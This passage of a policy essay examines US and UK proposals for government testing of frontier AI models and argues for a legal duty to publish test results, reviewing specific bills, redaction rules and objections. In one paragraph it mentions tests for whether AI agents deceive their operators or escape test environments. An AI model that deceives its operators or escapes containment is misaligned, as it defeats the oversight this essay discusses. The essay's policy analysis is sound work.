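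Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their broader draft in June, which would make rules like California's national. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, large developers would publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, with redactions allowed on much the same grounds as in SB 53. Private auditors licensed by the centre would check the developers and report to it. The summary includes no requirement for the centre to publish those audits or its own evaluations, so most of the new public information would come from the companies.

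The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill proposed by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would offer classified testing, give each developer a formal report, and send Congress an annual plan that summarises the results. It would also arrange independent assessments "to maintain transparency", but these too would be classified. The contents page of a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office lists an evaluation programme under almost the same headings.

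In September, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to Mills, the bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to their models before release so that the agency could check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA, unlike CAISI, has its own law that lets it refuse requests for information about its activities. The public might therefore learn less about new models if the NSA became the main tester, even though the government would learn more.

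### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then take over the majority. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, has called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

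Cantwell, who may return as chair of the Senate commerce committee, published her framework in October. NIST would set standards, and covered models would need an independent audit before release (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). She described the standards as "clear, transparent, enforceable", which would be hard to reconcile with a classified threshold. But the disclosure duties reported in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) fall on developers, who would have to publish risks and report serious incidents. A committee aide said the framework could become more than one bill and that later discussions would settle enforcement.

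Most of the obstacles to the Great American AI Act concern matters other than disclosure. Transformer reported that the bill had almost no chance in the current Congress because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and workers also opposed it. The sponsors have since introduced the part on audits and transparency reports separately, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Ted Cruz, the Republican who currently chairs the Senate committee, also wants federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state rules, so the argument over overriding state laws may return in January.

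In September, some senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The secretary could still keep that proof private.

A short bill about the centre has better prospects than a comprehensive law. The committee vote on H.R. 9363 was unanimous, and Cantwell co-sponsored a similar Senate bill, S. 3952, with the Republican Todd Young. Adding a duty to publish would not require Congress to override any state law. The bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and his administration reportedly stopped the centre's reports.

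### Could Parliament protect the British institute?

In Britain, by contrast, UK AISI publishes a lot, but no law requires it to continue. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a law that would make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The institute was still inside government when it moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026.

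Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a separate AI Authority in a private member's bill. The authority would coordinate existing regulators, so the bill would not establish the institute in law.

Kyle's plan would have made it harder for ministers to interfere with the institute's work, but it would not have guaranteed publication, since an independent body can also keep its results private. To protect what the public now gets, Parliament would have to write a duty to publish into the same law. The institute often releases more than the minimum now, and the duty should not be so detailed that it prevents this.

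### Objections to a duty to publish

Congress could create such a duty by changing "may" to "shall" in H.R. 9363 and adding a deadline and a list of grounds for redaction. Because nobody can list every danger in advance, the law could also allow a temporary delay in unforeseen cases, with an outside reviewer to confirm that the delay is still necessary. A redacted biology section could suggest that the testers found something, so the agency could withhold the same kinds of biological detail from every report.

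Cantwell's aide suggested dividing the testing by type of danger. Tests for biological or nuclear weapons risks might need national-security experts, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. This division would also suit publication, because findings about deception usually give attackers little help.

If testing remains voluntary, a developer that expects an unflattering report can decline to take part, which would leave Congress with fewer tests to publish. Compulsory access would remove that option. But Hawley, Blumenthal, Gottheimer and Lawler would all give the testing to departments that handle weapons or intelligence, and none of them is known to have combined it with a duty to publish. Developers might accept publication more readily if the rules were predictable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised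 the suspension of Fable 5 as the result of an informal, ad hoc evaluation, and contrasted it with a system whose requirements companies know beforehand. A company could plan more easily for a standard report on a known date than for a sudden government order based on evidence it had not seen.

Transparency advocates may object that a summary of a secret test still leaves the public dependent on the agency's judgement. Hickok argued that the president should have ordered a "robust and public evaluation standard", so that outsiders could examine the test as well as its result. But publishing the whole standard would let developers prepare for the tests and give attackers any dangerous tasks it contained. Publishing the method, scoring rules and a few retired tasks would meet much of Hickok's demand. UK AISI already publishes some of this, though no law requires it to.
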